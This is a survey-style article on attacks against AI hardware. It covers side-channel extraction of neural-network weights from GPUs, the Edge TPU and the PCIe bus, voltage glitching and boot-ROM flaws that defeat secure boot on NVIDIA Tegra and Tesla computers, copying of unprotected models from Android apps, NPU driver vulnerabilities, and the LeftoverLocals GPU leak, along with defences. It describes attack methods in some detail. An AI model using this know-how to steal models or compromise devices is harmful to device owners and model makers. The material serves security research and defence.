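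Encrypted memory contents can also leak information. Some trusted execution environments, which shield a program's data from the operating system, encrypt the same value at the same address identically every time, so someone who can read the encrypted memory can see when a value repeats. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used patterns in encrypted data to recover weights from networks inside such environments, and the weights were good enough to support severe bit-flip attacks.

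### Reading a model from a graphics card's bus

Zhu and colleagues could recover weights from the data sent to the graphics cards they attacked, rather than infer them from faint signals, because all of it was unencrypted. A separate graphics card exchanges data with the main processor over a link called PCIe. The attacker is a customer who has licensed a private model, has the machine on site and can fit a bus analyser between the processor and the card.

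The recording was hard to interpret. A single inference produced between one and four million data packets, often out of order, and only 1 to 2 per cent were useful. NVIDIA didn't publish the format of its commands, and the packets didn't label the layers. Zhu and colleagues first ran known models and built a database that linked each piece of GPU code to a type of layer. They then recorded the target model processing one image, put the packets in order, looked up the layers in the database and copied out the weights.

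Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies of all three models had exactly the same accuracy as the originals. The copies lacked only layers that are used in training and have no effect afterwards.

The largest of these models had 15 million weights. The analyser could store 4 GB in each direction, and the recording for a model of about 500 MB slightly exceeded that because it included so much other data. Zhu and colleagues note that some analysers have 64 GB of memory, and suggest recording a large model in parts. They also doubt that decoy traffic would help, since each program uses its own channel to the card and the attacker can filter by channel. Encrypting the link would stop the attack, but ordinary cards could not do this, and NVIDIA only later added the feature to server GPUs.

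### Recovering an architecture layer by layer

The Edge TPU is a small accelerator in Google's Coral boards and other products. Google does not disclose its internal design, so Kurian and colleagues had to work out even its clock speed, 500 MHz, from its radio emission. Their attacker doesn't need administrator rights. The attacker can run other models on the same board and choose the inputs, but never sees the target model's outputs.

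The attacker first records the target model during one inference, then builds a test model for each plausible first layer and records each one on the board. The layer types and settings in the study give about 5,500 possibilities. Software slides each test recording along the target's and finds the closest match, which identifies the layer and the moment it begins. The attacker fixes that layer, tries every possible second layer after it, and continues until the target recording ends.

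This order matters because a layer's signal depends on how much data reaches it. If the first layer has 8 filters, the second receives 8 channels of data, but if the first has 32, the second receives 32 and produces a different recording even when it is otherwise identical. Testing every pair of layers together would take about 31 million recordings, whereas testing them in sequence takes about 11,000.

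A serious mistake in an early layer could therefore spoil the recovery of later ones. If the attacker chose 8 filters when the real layer had 32, every candidate for the next layer would process too little data, and the correct one might no longer match best. Kurian and colleagues did not see errors spread like this. They recovered the layer settings of 14 out of 18 models perfectly, and the errors in the other four were slight, such as 963 nodes in a layer instead of 965. These results are weak evidence of what a larger error would do. The team suggests going back to the next-best guess when the match becomes poor.

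The 99.91 per cent figure also leaves out part of the architecture. Many networks have shortcuts that carry data past several layers and combine it with later results. An attacker can see from the recording that two streams combine but not always where they came from, and the figure was calculated as if the attacker had guessed these connections correctly. The search took about three hours per layer, which ranged from three and a half days for the shortest model in the study to a month for the longest, which had 242 layers. The attack did not recover any weights.

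### From architecture to weights

Errors are a bigger problem when the attacker wants the weights. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs from the weights recovered in the first. Suppose those weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01 and a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 1. The rounding errors will typically add up to about 0.03, and could reach 0.5. Even a small error changes many of the lower bits in later products, so the predicted counts of 1s become less reliable and a wrong weight may fit better than the right one. Horváth and colleagues concluded from simulations that this spread of errors makes existing weight-extraction methods inefficient.

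*BarraCUDA* is the most demanding test of weight extraction among these experiments, because a GPU does many calculations at once and their signals partly hide one another. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks from two Jetson boards and placed a probe beside capacitors in the power supply. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture and has an identical board to practise on. By changing one weight at a time on the practice board, they found when the radio signal depended on each weight.

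They then used the correlation method on the GPU's running totals as it multiplies and adds. For 16-bit weights, they tested all 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5. On the older Jetson Nano, the attack needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect, compared with 1,000 on Batina and colleagues' microcontroller. On the Orin Nano, it needed at most 3 million, which took a day.

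The newer board's GPU multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in one instruction and adds the results, so beyond the first layer the attacker has to guess four weights at once, with about 4.3 billion combinations. If three of the four inputs are zero, only one weight affects the result. Horvath and colleagues used this method successfully on a single fully connected layer, where they could choose the inputs directly. They propose finding inputs that produce the right zeros deeper in a network, but have not shown that this works.

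Once the recordings were ready, each weight took five or six minutes of computing. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one graphics card about 11 years, or 100 cards about six weeks. The full model has millions of weights, and Horvath and colleagues did not have the computing power to extract it, but they think a well-funded company or a state would. An 8-billion-weight language model would take one card about 76,000 years at five minutes per weight, so the attack would need to be much faster to extract a model of that size.

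### Measurements without a probe

Some attacks need only software on the same machine or one connected to it. Leaky DNN recovers layer details on a shared GPU by timing how the chip switches between programs. Another attack runs a program on one GPU and exploits competition for cache memory to gather information about work on a linked GPU. Attackers have also recovered other users' inputs from remote power readings on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that cloud companies rent out.

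Matrix units built into ordinary processors can also leak information. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Intel's AMX, a unit that multiplies large matrices and whose timing depends on the values it processes. A program that can measure time precisely may therefore learn something about those values without special equipment.

Recent work on commercial edge accelerators has moved from recovering the model to recovering the user's inputs. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recover inputs from the Edge TPU's radio emission, and give biometric features and medical images as examples of the sensitive data such devices process. The experiments on Jetson boards, the Edge TPU and GeForce cards used image networks. Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, among the directions for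 future research.

### How practical these attacks are

Sceptics can question the conditions of most of the experiments. Potluri and Koushanfar found that about 64 per cent of published work on attacks and defences concerned chips that do one calculation at a time, although most commercial accelerators do many in parallel. The physical attacks in Horváth and colleagues' survey assume that the target has no countermeasures and that the attacker has an identical device to practise on. Of the 12 attacks in the survey that recover only the architecture, five only rank candidates from a list of known models, so they would fail on a new design. Kurian and colleagues overcame that limit, but their attacker has to run thousands of test models on the board, which a locked consumer product may not allow.

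Some of the equipment is very cheap, however. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) clipped a $3 magnetic sensor to a graphics card's power cable and recovered the layers and settings of a wide range of networks, including randomly designed ones. The attacker often owns the device, and can buy a second one for practice and leave the equipment running for weeks. Every unit of a product usually contains the same model, so the attacker only has to extract it once.

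It is therefore realistic to recover an architecture from a device in hand or to copy a whole model from an unencrypted PCIe link. Extracting all the weights of a modern network from radio signals is much less realistic, at least without a large budget. It also makes sense only if there is no easier way, and on many devices the attacker can copy an unencrypted model file.

### Shuffling, masking and steady traffic

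When Horvath and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA acknowledged them and advised users to prevent physical access. That is reasonable advice for a factory or hospital, but it can't protect a model from the device's owner. Metal shielding has the same weakness, since the owner can remove it.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run, so the attacker no longer knows when the chip uses a particular weight. If the chip shuffles nine multiplications, as in a 3 × 3 filter, the one the attacker is targeting occurs at a given moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, and because the number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 81 times as many. But an attacker who adds up the readings from all nine moments needs only about nine times as many. On the Orin Nano, that would raise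 the average from 300,000 recordings to 2.7 million, still below the 3 million that Horvath and colleagues needed for the hardest weights. Shuffling hundreds or thousands of operations would give much better protection.

Adding enough noise to halve the correlation makes the attacker collect four times as many recordings. To counter attacks that recover the model's architecture, Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations at random between layers, which would misalign the target recording with the test recordings.

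Masking removes the link between the signal and the secret instead of blurring it. In each run, the chip picks a random number r and splits the weight w into r and w − r. It multiplies the input x by each part separately:

x · w = x · r + x · (w − r)

Each part looks random on its own, so readings of either multiplication reveal nothing about w. The chip must do at least twice as many multiplications, and it needs a steady supply of random numbers and a more complicated way to compute activation functions. If both parts come from main memory, the weight traffic also doubles, which would lower the maximum output of the 8-billion-weight language model discussed earlier from 25 tokens a second to 12.5. Splitting the weights only after they reach the chip avoids the extra traffic but leaves the loading step unprotected.

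Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure with less overhead for 16-bit networks. A GPU normally starts each running total at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks in the study, because their biases are in a different number format from the running totals.

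*CSI Neural Network*, *BarraCUDA* and *TPUXtract* propose these defences but don't build them, so they report no measured overheads for the attacked chips. Batina and colleagues warn that shuffling and masking could slow a network considerably, and that good random number generators are expensive to include in a chip.

None of these measures hides the size of memory transfers. An accelerator could hide it by padding every layer's traffic to the same length, but this adds a lot of traffic when layers differ in size. If the largest layer moves 4 MB and the average layer 1 MB, padding them all to 4 MB quadruples the traffic, and a chip limited by memory bandwidth would run at about a quarter of its normal speed.

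## From 2018: edge devices in an attacker's hands

The built-in protections of a camera, robot, car or phone determine whether an attacker can simply copy the model file from it. The attacker may be the device's owner, who can open the case, attach equipment, retry an attack for months and refuse security updates.

Some attackers want to change the model, not just copy it. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser. An attacker extracts the model, adds a hidden response to certain markings, and puts it back in the app. A carefully made sticker on a real sign then makes the app misread it.

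### From a fused key to a running model

Protection begins in the factory, where the maker burns secret keys into fuses, tiny switches in the chip that can be set only once. When the device starts, a small processor runs code from read-only memory, known as the boot ROM. This code loads the next program and checks its digital signature, which only someone with the maker's private key can produce. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system, in a process called secure boot. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes secure boot on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, where NVIDIA signs and encrypts the second program in this chain and the company building the product can sign the later ones.

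Software that has passed these checks can unlock the storage. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* explains how this works on NVIDIA's Jetson boards. A trusted application, running separately from the operating system, derives a passphrase from a protected key and gives it to the start-up script, which opens the encrypted disk. The device can then load the model into its LPDDR memory. The NPU copies the weights into its scratchpad unencrypted, because its multipliers can't use encrypted numbers.

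| Link in the chain | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|
| Key fused into the chip | The other keys and the software that it protects, possibly including the model's key |
| Boot ROM | Control of the device before any signature check, and often the fused keys too |
| Signed software | The privileges of whichever program failed, and a chance to replace the model |
| Encrypted storage | The model file and the user's data, even from a device that is switched off |
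| Decrypted weights in LPDDR | A usable copy of the model, with no key needed |
| Plaintext inside the NPU | Pieces of the weights and of the user's data, which the attacker has to reassemble |

A failure early in the chain usually undoes the later protections. An attacker who controls the boot ROM doesn't have to break the disk encryption, because the device will decrypt the disk for its own software. Even perfect secure boot doesn't protect the weights if an ordinary program can read them from memory after they are decrypted.

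### Boot code that nobody can repair

Temkin's 2018 *Vulnerability Disclosure* reported a flaw called Fusée Gelée in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1. The chip has a recovery mode that accepts software over USB when normal start-up fails. This mode requires signed commands, but an error in its USB code let a connected computer overwrite the boot processor's working memory and take control without a valid signature. The boot ROM lacked common safeguards against this kind of error, apparently to keep it small.

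The attacker's code ran before the chip locked away its secrets, so it could read keys stored in the fuses and start any software on the main processor with the highest privileges. The best-known target was the Nintendo Switch games console, but SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) also lists Google's Pixel C tablet and the NVIDIA Shield media player. Temkin believed that earlier Tegra chips had the same flaw. The hacking group fail0verflow wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that the bug was so obvious that several people had found it independently.

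Boot code is permanent because if an ordinary update could rewrite it, an attacker who briefly gained control could too, and the device would have no trustworthy place to start from. But this makes mistakes in the code permanent as well. NVIDIA had allowed for this with a small set of fuses that could hold corrections to the boot ROM. However, setting another fuse at the end of production blocked access to them, so only chips still in the factory could be corrected. For devices already sold, Temkin proposed no fix and suggested warning owners so that they could switch to other products.

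### A brief drop in voltage

Fault injection can defeat a security check even if the code has no bugs. A processor works reliably only within a certain voltage range. If the voltage briefly drops below that range, the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects unsigned software. Smartcard makers began protecting their products against such voltage glitches around 2000.

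Bittner and colleagues tried the method on the Tegra X2, a chip for machine learning and games that Tesla used in its driver-assistance computers and Mercedes in its infotainment systems. They found that the boot ROM contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader accepts unsigned code and runs it with the highest privileges. On chips sold to customers, the boot ROM reads the fuses and skips the loader, but a glitch at that moment made the processor take the wrong branch and run it.

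The first successes came after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once Bittner and colleagues knew the timing, the attack worked in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. The equipment was cheap and easy to buy. They read out the whole boot ROM and the keys in the fuses, then used them to decrypt the next stage of NVIDIA's software. They also point out that a small circuit hidden in a car or robot could repeat the glitch at every start with little delay.

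NVIDIA reproduced the attack and told the team that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For the X2, it suggested covering sensitive parts with tough epoxy or fixed metal shields, and building capacitors into the circuit board to smooth out glitches. These measures make the attack harder, but an attacker who needs only one unit could move the chip to a custom board without them.

Software can make glitching harder by repeating important checks. If a glitch gets past one check in 1 per cent of attempts and each attempt takes a second, an attacker needs about 100 seconds on average. If the code checks twice and each check needs its own independent glitch, the success rate falls to 0.01 per cent and the average time rises to nearly three hours. That delay would discourage a thief in a car park, but it is a minor obstacle for someone who has the device on a workbench. Bittner and colleagues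 found most of the recommended software countermeasures in leaked boot code for a revised Tegra X1, but none in the X2. They recommend combining these countermeasures with circuits that detect voltage drops, and warn that some glitches may escape detection.

In December 2023 German researchers presented a glitching attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a summary of their talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, reports that they gained full control and could extract any code or user data. They also obtained the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. According to the summary, the hardware's security had protected Autopilot's machine-learning models from competitors.

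The equipment cost about £520, according to Secure-IC's *How researchers attacked and broke TESLA Autopilot using Voltage glitch?*. But Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, says the team spent several months adjusting its circuit and the computer's board to get the right pulse. The part of the chip that the team attacked had its own power supply line, which made it easier to glitch.

The same year, *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* described a glitching attack on the AMD processor in Tesla's infotainment system. The attack gave the researchers control that survived updates and let them decrypt private data such as the owner's phonebook and calendar. A thief or a later owner could do the same, so these attacks threaten a device's users as well as its manufacturer.

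### Mistakes in trusted software

Newer Jetson boards have had flaws in later stages of the boot chain. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the firmware recovery mode of Jetson and IGX Orin systems that could let someone with physical access load untrusted code. As on the Tegra X1, the flaw was in a feature meant for repairs, but this time NVIDIA could correct it with an update.

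Several more flaws became public in 2026. *CVE-2026-24154*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one that lets someone with physical access to the board tamper with the instructions given to Linux as it starts. VulDB's *NVIDIA Jetson Xavier/Jetson Orin/Jetson Thor up to 38.2 on Linux* lists another in the component that handles the disk key. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* describes a third, caused by an insecure default setting, that could expose encrypted data.

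Kaiser, a researcher at the security company ONEKEY, built on the first two. In September 2026 he published a way to bypass secure boot on the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor series and recover the key to the encrypted disk. NVIDIA's start-up script read an unprotected configuration file and ran part of its contents as a command. Secure boot couldn't prevent this because the script had a valid NVIDIA signature, which shows that NVIDIA approved the script and nobody has changed it since, but not that it is free of mistakes.

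Kaiser considers NVIDIA's overall design for disk encryption sound. ONEKEY found the flaw during an audit in May and reported it a week later. When the advisory came out, NVIDIA had fixed three of the four affected software branches, but not the one for two Jetson Thor modules.

An update that fixes such a flaw protects an owner against thieves. It gives less protection to a company that wants to keep its model from the owner, because the owner can keep the device offline and running the old software. The company can refuse to send new models to devices that haven't updated, but the model already on the disk remains exposed.

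### Models that ship without protection

On phones, an attacker often doesn't need to break any of these protections. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps with machine-learning models on the device, 602 (41 per cent) left their models unprotected. Anyone could download such an app, unpack it and copy the model.

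To tell protected models from unprotected ones, Sun and colleagues measured each file's entropy, or how random it looked, on a scale from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Most ordinary model files in one of the stores scored between 3.5 and 7.5, because weights and layer names contain patterns. Good encryption removes these patterns, so the team counted a file as encrypted only if it scored at least 7.99 and wasn't simply compressed.

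The share of apps with protected models was 26 per cent on Google Play, compared with 59 and 66 per cent in the Chinese stores. Sun and colleagues suggest that greater awareness or higher risk may explain the difference. Many Chinese apps also used models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, whose business depends on keeping their models secret.

Encryption often failed too. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so the team ran apps on a phone and copied the models from memory. Some developers had encrypted the file several times or encrypted the surrounding code, but this made no difference once the decrypted weights were in memory. Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 66 per cent. The 18 distinct models they recovered were used in 347 apps, which they put at 43 per cent of all apps with protected models, so the 66 per cent evidently covers only the apps they tested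 this way. Including the 602 apps without protection, an attacker of modest skill could copy the models from 949 of the 1,468 apps, or about 65 per cent.

These numbers are probably too low, because Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and their search missed 30 of the 219 machine-learning apps in a test set. The recovered models included products for face recognition, bank-card reading and liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a real person and not a photograph. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so a single theft could affect many companies.

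Newer studies suggest the same but don't provide an equivalent count. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that *DeMistify*, a later tool that extracts models from Android apps and reuses the code around them, got 82.73 per cent of models to run. *THEMIS* (2025) describes most models in apps as unprotected, but cites Sun and colleagues as part of its evidence. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found 1,883 models in apps for Apple's phones. It warns that its search may have missed encrypted or disguised ones, so it can't show what proportion developers protect.

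### Can a sold device keep a secret?

Makers could respond by treating the weights on any device they sell as public, because they have to protect every link on every unit for years, while an attacker can choose the weakest unit and needs to succeed only once. Giving each device a different key stops someone who has broken into one car from reading the data in another, but both cars contain the same model, so breaking into one is still enough to steal it. *THEMIS* assumes that an attacker can extract the model and adds a watermark, a set of unusual responses that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The watermark can't prevent a theft, but it can support a legal claim afterwards.

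The opposing view is that no device is unbreakable, so defences should be judged by whether stealing a model takes more effort than the model is worth. xckevin argues for several layers of defence on these grounds in *End-to-End Android On-Device AI Model Security*, an engineer's account of work on a phone language model. Much of the necessary hardware already exists. Android developers have had access to hardware-protected keys since 2011, as Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2026) note in *KeyDroid*, and the hardware can keep a key safe even from an attacker who controls the operating system. But if an app uses the key to decrypt a model into ordinary memory, the attacker can copy the weights without extracting the key, as Sun and colleagues did.

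The weights therefore need protection while the model runs. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal world for the main operating system and apps, and a secure world for a small amount of trusted software. The hardware prevents software in the normal world from accessing memory assigned to the secure world. The secure world is a trusted execution environment (TEE), and in principle the whole model could run inside it.

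Speed is the main obstacle, because the secure world usually has no access to the accelerator. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, measured the effect on a board with a Rockchip processor. An 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt on the main processor. The NPU made this step 12.5 times faster, which would cut it to about 13 seconds. It made writing the answer only 1.3 times faster, because that step depends mostly on how fast the weights arrive from memory.

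Some designs compromise by keeping part of the model in the secure world and running the rest, with its weights scrambled, on an accelerator outside it. Wang and colleagues point out that several scrambling methods don't work with quantised models, which phones need. They also note that many private models begin as public ones, and an attacker can use the public version to help recover what the scrambling hides. The TEESlice design trains the model so that the private information stays in the secure world and the exposed weights reveal little. This division makes sense if the exposed weights were already public, but it requires changing and retraining the model.

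*TZ-LLM* instead puts the entire model in protected memory and lets the NPU work on it there. The model needs 8 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB, so reserving the space permanently would be wasteful. The simplest way of loading it on demand adds 11.6 seconds before the first word. *TZ-LLM* hides much of this delay by decrypting later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones, which is possible because a language model normally uses its layers in the same order every time.

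The normal and secure worlds also have to share the NPU. Its full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and moving it into the secure world would also move its bugs there. Wang and colleagues wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts protected jobs and handles their completion, and left scheduling to the ordinary driver. Before a protected job, the secure driver takes over the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to the protected memory. If it granted access first, an ordinary job that was still running could read the weights.

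*TZ-LLM* took on average 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first word than an unprotected version that used the same loading method, depending on the model and task. After that it generated text 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. Most users would accept such a delay, so speed is no longer a strong argument against protecting a whole model on a phone. But the prototype needed changes to the operating system and the NPU driver, which an app developer can't make alone.

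This design would stop the memory copying that worked on Android apps and prevent an administrator from reading weights out of shared memory, as Naskar did on a Jetson board. It wouldn't stop all attacks on devices that an owner can open. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who taps the wires to the LPDDR chips can still read the weights. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks, along with power and radio measurement. They also rely on secure boot to guarantee that the trusted software is genuine. A boot flaw like the one in the Tegra X1 would let an attacker replace that software and the rules that keep the normal world out.

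The evidence supports each view for a different kind of attacker. A protected path to the NPU can defeat a malicious app, or an owner who has taken over only the phone's operating system. It also makes copying a model much harder for the many people who can follow instructions but can't modify a circuit board. At best, it delays a well-funded competitor. Sun and colleagues estimate that a stolen model can save the thief millions of dollars, while the Autopilot attack took £520 of equipment and several months of skilled work. The protection may be enough for a model that its maker will replace within a year, but relying on it would be rash for a model that must stay secret for the ten or more years a car is on the road.

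Secrecy is an especially poor defence for a model that performs a security check. An attacker with a copy of a liveness detector can search privately for images that fool it, then use them on real phones. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need a copy. In the iOS study, 17.63 per cent of the models had public counterparts similar enough for the researchers to prepare attacks on those instead. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) examines the same kind of risk in an Android service that detects sensitive images on the phone. Yet research on defences concentrates on theft. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works and found that half of the proposed defences aimed to protect the model as property. None of the defences addressed inputs crafted to fool the model, although attacks using such inputs made up about a third of those published.

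## From 2020: NPU drivers and shared chips

An attacker can target a phone's NPU without physical access to the phone. A malicious app may be able to take over the whole phone through a flaw in the software that passes work to the NPU. Since 2020, researchers have found many such flaws, and attackers have used at least a few of them.

### From an app to the NPU

Qualcomm's Hexagon is a digital signal processor (DSP), a type of chip designed for sound and video. Phones with Qualcomm chips also use it to run neural networks. *Pwn2Own Qualcomm DSP* (Makkaveev, 2021) traces a request from an app to Hexagon. The app calls a library function, and the library packs the function's number and data into a message. It passes the message through a device file to the driver, which forwards it through shared memory. Hexagon runs its own small operating system, where a matching library unpacks the message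 and carries out the request. Qualcomm signs the code that runs on Hexagon and publishes little of it, so outsiders mostly have to study it without the source.

The driver gives both processors access to the same buffers, because copying every camera frame from one to the other would waste time and energy. It tracks where each buffer is, how long it is and which jobs are still using it.

Apps can't always open the device file. Google's Pixel phones, for example, block them from it. But Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reports that on some devices a system service can give an app limited access by passing it an open connection to the driver.

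The driver is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, which Android uses, all drivers share one address space. A flaw in any of them could therefore compromise the whole kernel, as *SyzParam* (2025) points out.

### How a miscounted buffer can give away the phone

If two jobs are using a buffer, the driver's record for it has a count of 2. Each job should lower the count by one when it ends. When the count reaches zero, the driver frees the memory holding the record, and the kernel can use that memory for something else.

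If a mistake lowers the count twice for one job, the driver frees the record while the other job still has its address. A malicious app can then try to make the kernel store data chosen by the app in the freed memory. When the remaining job ends, the driver reads this data as if it were the old record, including any memory addresses in it. This is called a use-after-free flaw. A skilled attacker can often use it to let the app read and change any kernel memory, including the entries that determine the app's privileges.

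Samsung's NPU driver had a related flaw, CVE-2022-22265. Jin, an Android security researcher, explains that when an app supplied an invalid list of data formats, the driver rejected the list and freed its memory but kept the address. A later clean-up step freed the same memory again, when the kernel might have been using it for something else. The app could control the size of the memory and when it was freed the second time, which made the flaw easy to exploit. The fix erased the stored address after freeing the memory.

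Attackers were using this flaw by early 2021, when any app could open the driver's device file. Their exploit gave an ordinary app control of kernel memory. Jin traces the flaw back to Samsung's first NPU, in the Exynos 9820 chip of the Galaxy S10. He thinks the attackers probably found it while studying an earlier flaw whose exploit code was public.

A researcher reported the flaw to Samsung in September 2021. The official fix came in January 2022, although some Galaxy S20 software apparently had it months earlier. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2023, according to a Western Australian government notice, WA SOC's *Samsung Mobile Devices Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2023).

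### Flaws on both sides of Hexagon

Makkaveev's team at the security company Check Point looked for flaws in the code that runs on Hexagon itself. They ran Hexagon libraries in an emulator on a PC and fed them automatically altered inputs, a method called fuzzing. Every library they tested crashed, and they reported about 400 distinct crashes to Qualcomm.

Many of the flaws came from Qualcomm's development kit, which generates the code that unpacks messages. In some places this code checked lengths as signed numbers, so a length of −1 would pass a check against a limit of 100 bytes. Later code may read the same 32 bits as an unsigned number, which makes the length 4,294,967,295. Phone makers that used the kit got these mistakes in their own libraries through the generated code.

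Installing a corrected library didn't solve the problem, because Hexagon checked a library's signature but not its version. A malicious app could include an old library with a known flaw, and Hexagon would accept it because Qualcomm's signature was still valid. The app could even use a library that another manufacturer had made for a different phone.

Makkaveev's team ran its own code on Hexagon and gained privileged access there. An attacker with this access could restart the phone, take over the processing of camera video or hide malware from antivirus programs, which don't scan Hexagon code. The attacker would still not have full control of Android, whose access rules limited Hexagon's file requests to a few directories. When the findings became public in August 2020, Android Authority's *Millions of Android phones are vulnerable to a Snapdragon security flaw* (2020) reported no known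 attacks. Qualcomm fixed the flaws in its November update.

Attackers have exploited the driver on the main processor. Zero Day Engineering lists one flaw in it, CVE-2023-33063, that Google's trackers reported as exploited in October 2023. In 2024 Google received crash logs that Amnesty International had collected from another attack, but not the attack program. The logs pointed to the same driver. Jenkins and a colleague searched the driver's code and found six flaws in less than three months.

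One of them, CVE-2024-43047, was consistent with the crashes. When Hexagon finishes a job, it returns identifiers for some of the buffers it used, and the driver lowers the count for each. But the driver could match an identifier to the wrong record and free a buffer that another job was still using. Conghui Wang of Amnesty found that code running on Hexagon could cause the same error by returning false identifiers. Qualcomm's repair frees such a buffer only when the driver finds a reference to it, according to Security Affairs' *Qualcomm fixed a zero-day exploited limited, targeted attacks*.

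Jenkins could not prove that the attackers had used this exact flaw, but he was confident that they were exploiting the driver. One log contained a file timestamp from 17 December 2023. TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack* gives 29 July 2024, more than seven months later, as the date the flaw was reported to Qualcomm. Qualcomm began notifying customers on 2 September and published its bulletin in October. The flaw affected dozens of chipsets. According to Help Net Security's *Qualcomm zero-day under targeted exploitation (CVE-2024-43047)* (2024), an attacker with low privileges on the phone could trigger it without any user action.

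*Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covered phone NPU designs from Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm. STAR Labs' advisory on CVE-2025-23107 describes a missing length check in the NPU driver for the Exynos 1480 and 2400, which could let an app write beyond the end of a buffer. STAR Labs tested a Galaxy S24+ and reported the flaw in December 2024, and Samsung released a fix in June 2025. The advisory mentions no attacks.

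### The same mistakes on laptops

Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs, laptops with NPUs for running AI models locally, in May 2024. A 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *(Mis)adventures with Copilot+*, demonstrated bugs from two NPU vendors.

AMD (2025) disclosed three integer overflows in its NPU driver. An integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. For example, 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes need just over 4 GiB, but a 32-bit number can't hold that total and wraps around to 65,536. A driver that reserved only 65,536 bytes would have room for one item, and writing the rest would overwrite whatever came next in memory. AMD did not publish the details of the flaws but confirmed that they allowed writes outside the intended memory.

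Intel (2025) published a bulletin on its NPU driver in November. Intel (2026) disclosed three firmware flaws in February, and its May bulletin (2026) covered two more problems. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20731* (2026) each listed another flaw in the driver.

| Disclosure | Problems | Possible effects | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, April 2025 | Three integer overflows, unsafe folder permissions | Corrupted memory, higher privileges | Ryzen AI Software 1.3 |
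| Intel, November 2025 | Two access-control or code-handling flaws, data left uncleared | Denial of service, limited data leak | Linux 1.16.0, Windows 32.0.100.4023 |
| Intel, February 2026 | Three faulty checks in firmware | Denial of service, limited data corruption | Linux 1.24.0, Windows 32.0.100.4297 |
| Intel, May 2026 | Faulty check in firmware, unsafe installer permissions | Denial of service, higher privileges | Linux 1.26.0, Windows 32.0.100.4511 |
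| INCIBE and Lutra Security, August 2026 | Out-of-bounds read, faulty buffer limits | Denial of service | "All versions" listed as affected |

None of these disclosures mentions attacks. Intel employees found six of the eight flaws in the company's first three bulletins, so the list is growing partly because Intel is checking its own product. Most of the Intel flaws let a program make the system or NPU unavailable, which is less serious than the kernel takeovers on phones.

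### LeftoverLocals: reading another user's chat

Programs that share a chip can also leak data without corrupting anything. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that several GPUs left one program's data in local memory, the GPU's equivalent of a scratchpad, where the next program could read it. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs and could copy out the data with a program under ten lines long.

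A GPU has many compute units, each with its own local memory. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total. A GPU usually finishes one small program before starting the next, and a neural network runs as a series of these programs. An attacker's program can run between two layers and copy what the victim's program left in local memory. For a language model with 7 billion weights and about 33 layers, this adds up to 181 MB per query. That matches 33 copies of 5.5 MB, so the figure evidently counts one pass through the model, and a long answer requires many passes.

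Even this is only part of the data, because many layers use hundreds of megabytes. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore assumed that the victim was using a public model. The leaked data included about 80 MB of weights, which was enough to identify the model, so the attacker could download a complete copy.

The attacker next looked for the input to the model's last layer, which, at 4 KB, fit entirely in local memory. The last layer multiplies this input by 128 MB of weights to choose the next token. The attacker had those weights from the public copy, so could repeat the multiplication and get the token. Doing this for each token reproduced the model's answer, but not the user's question.

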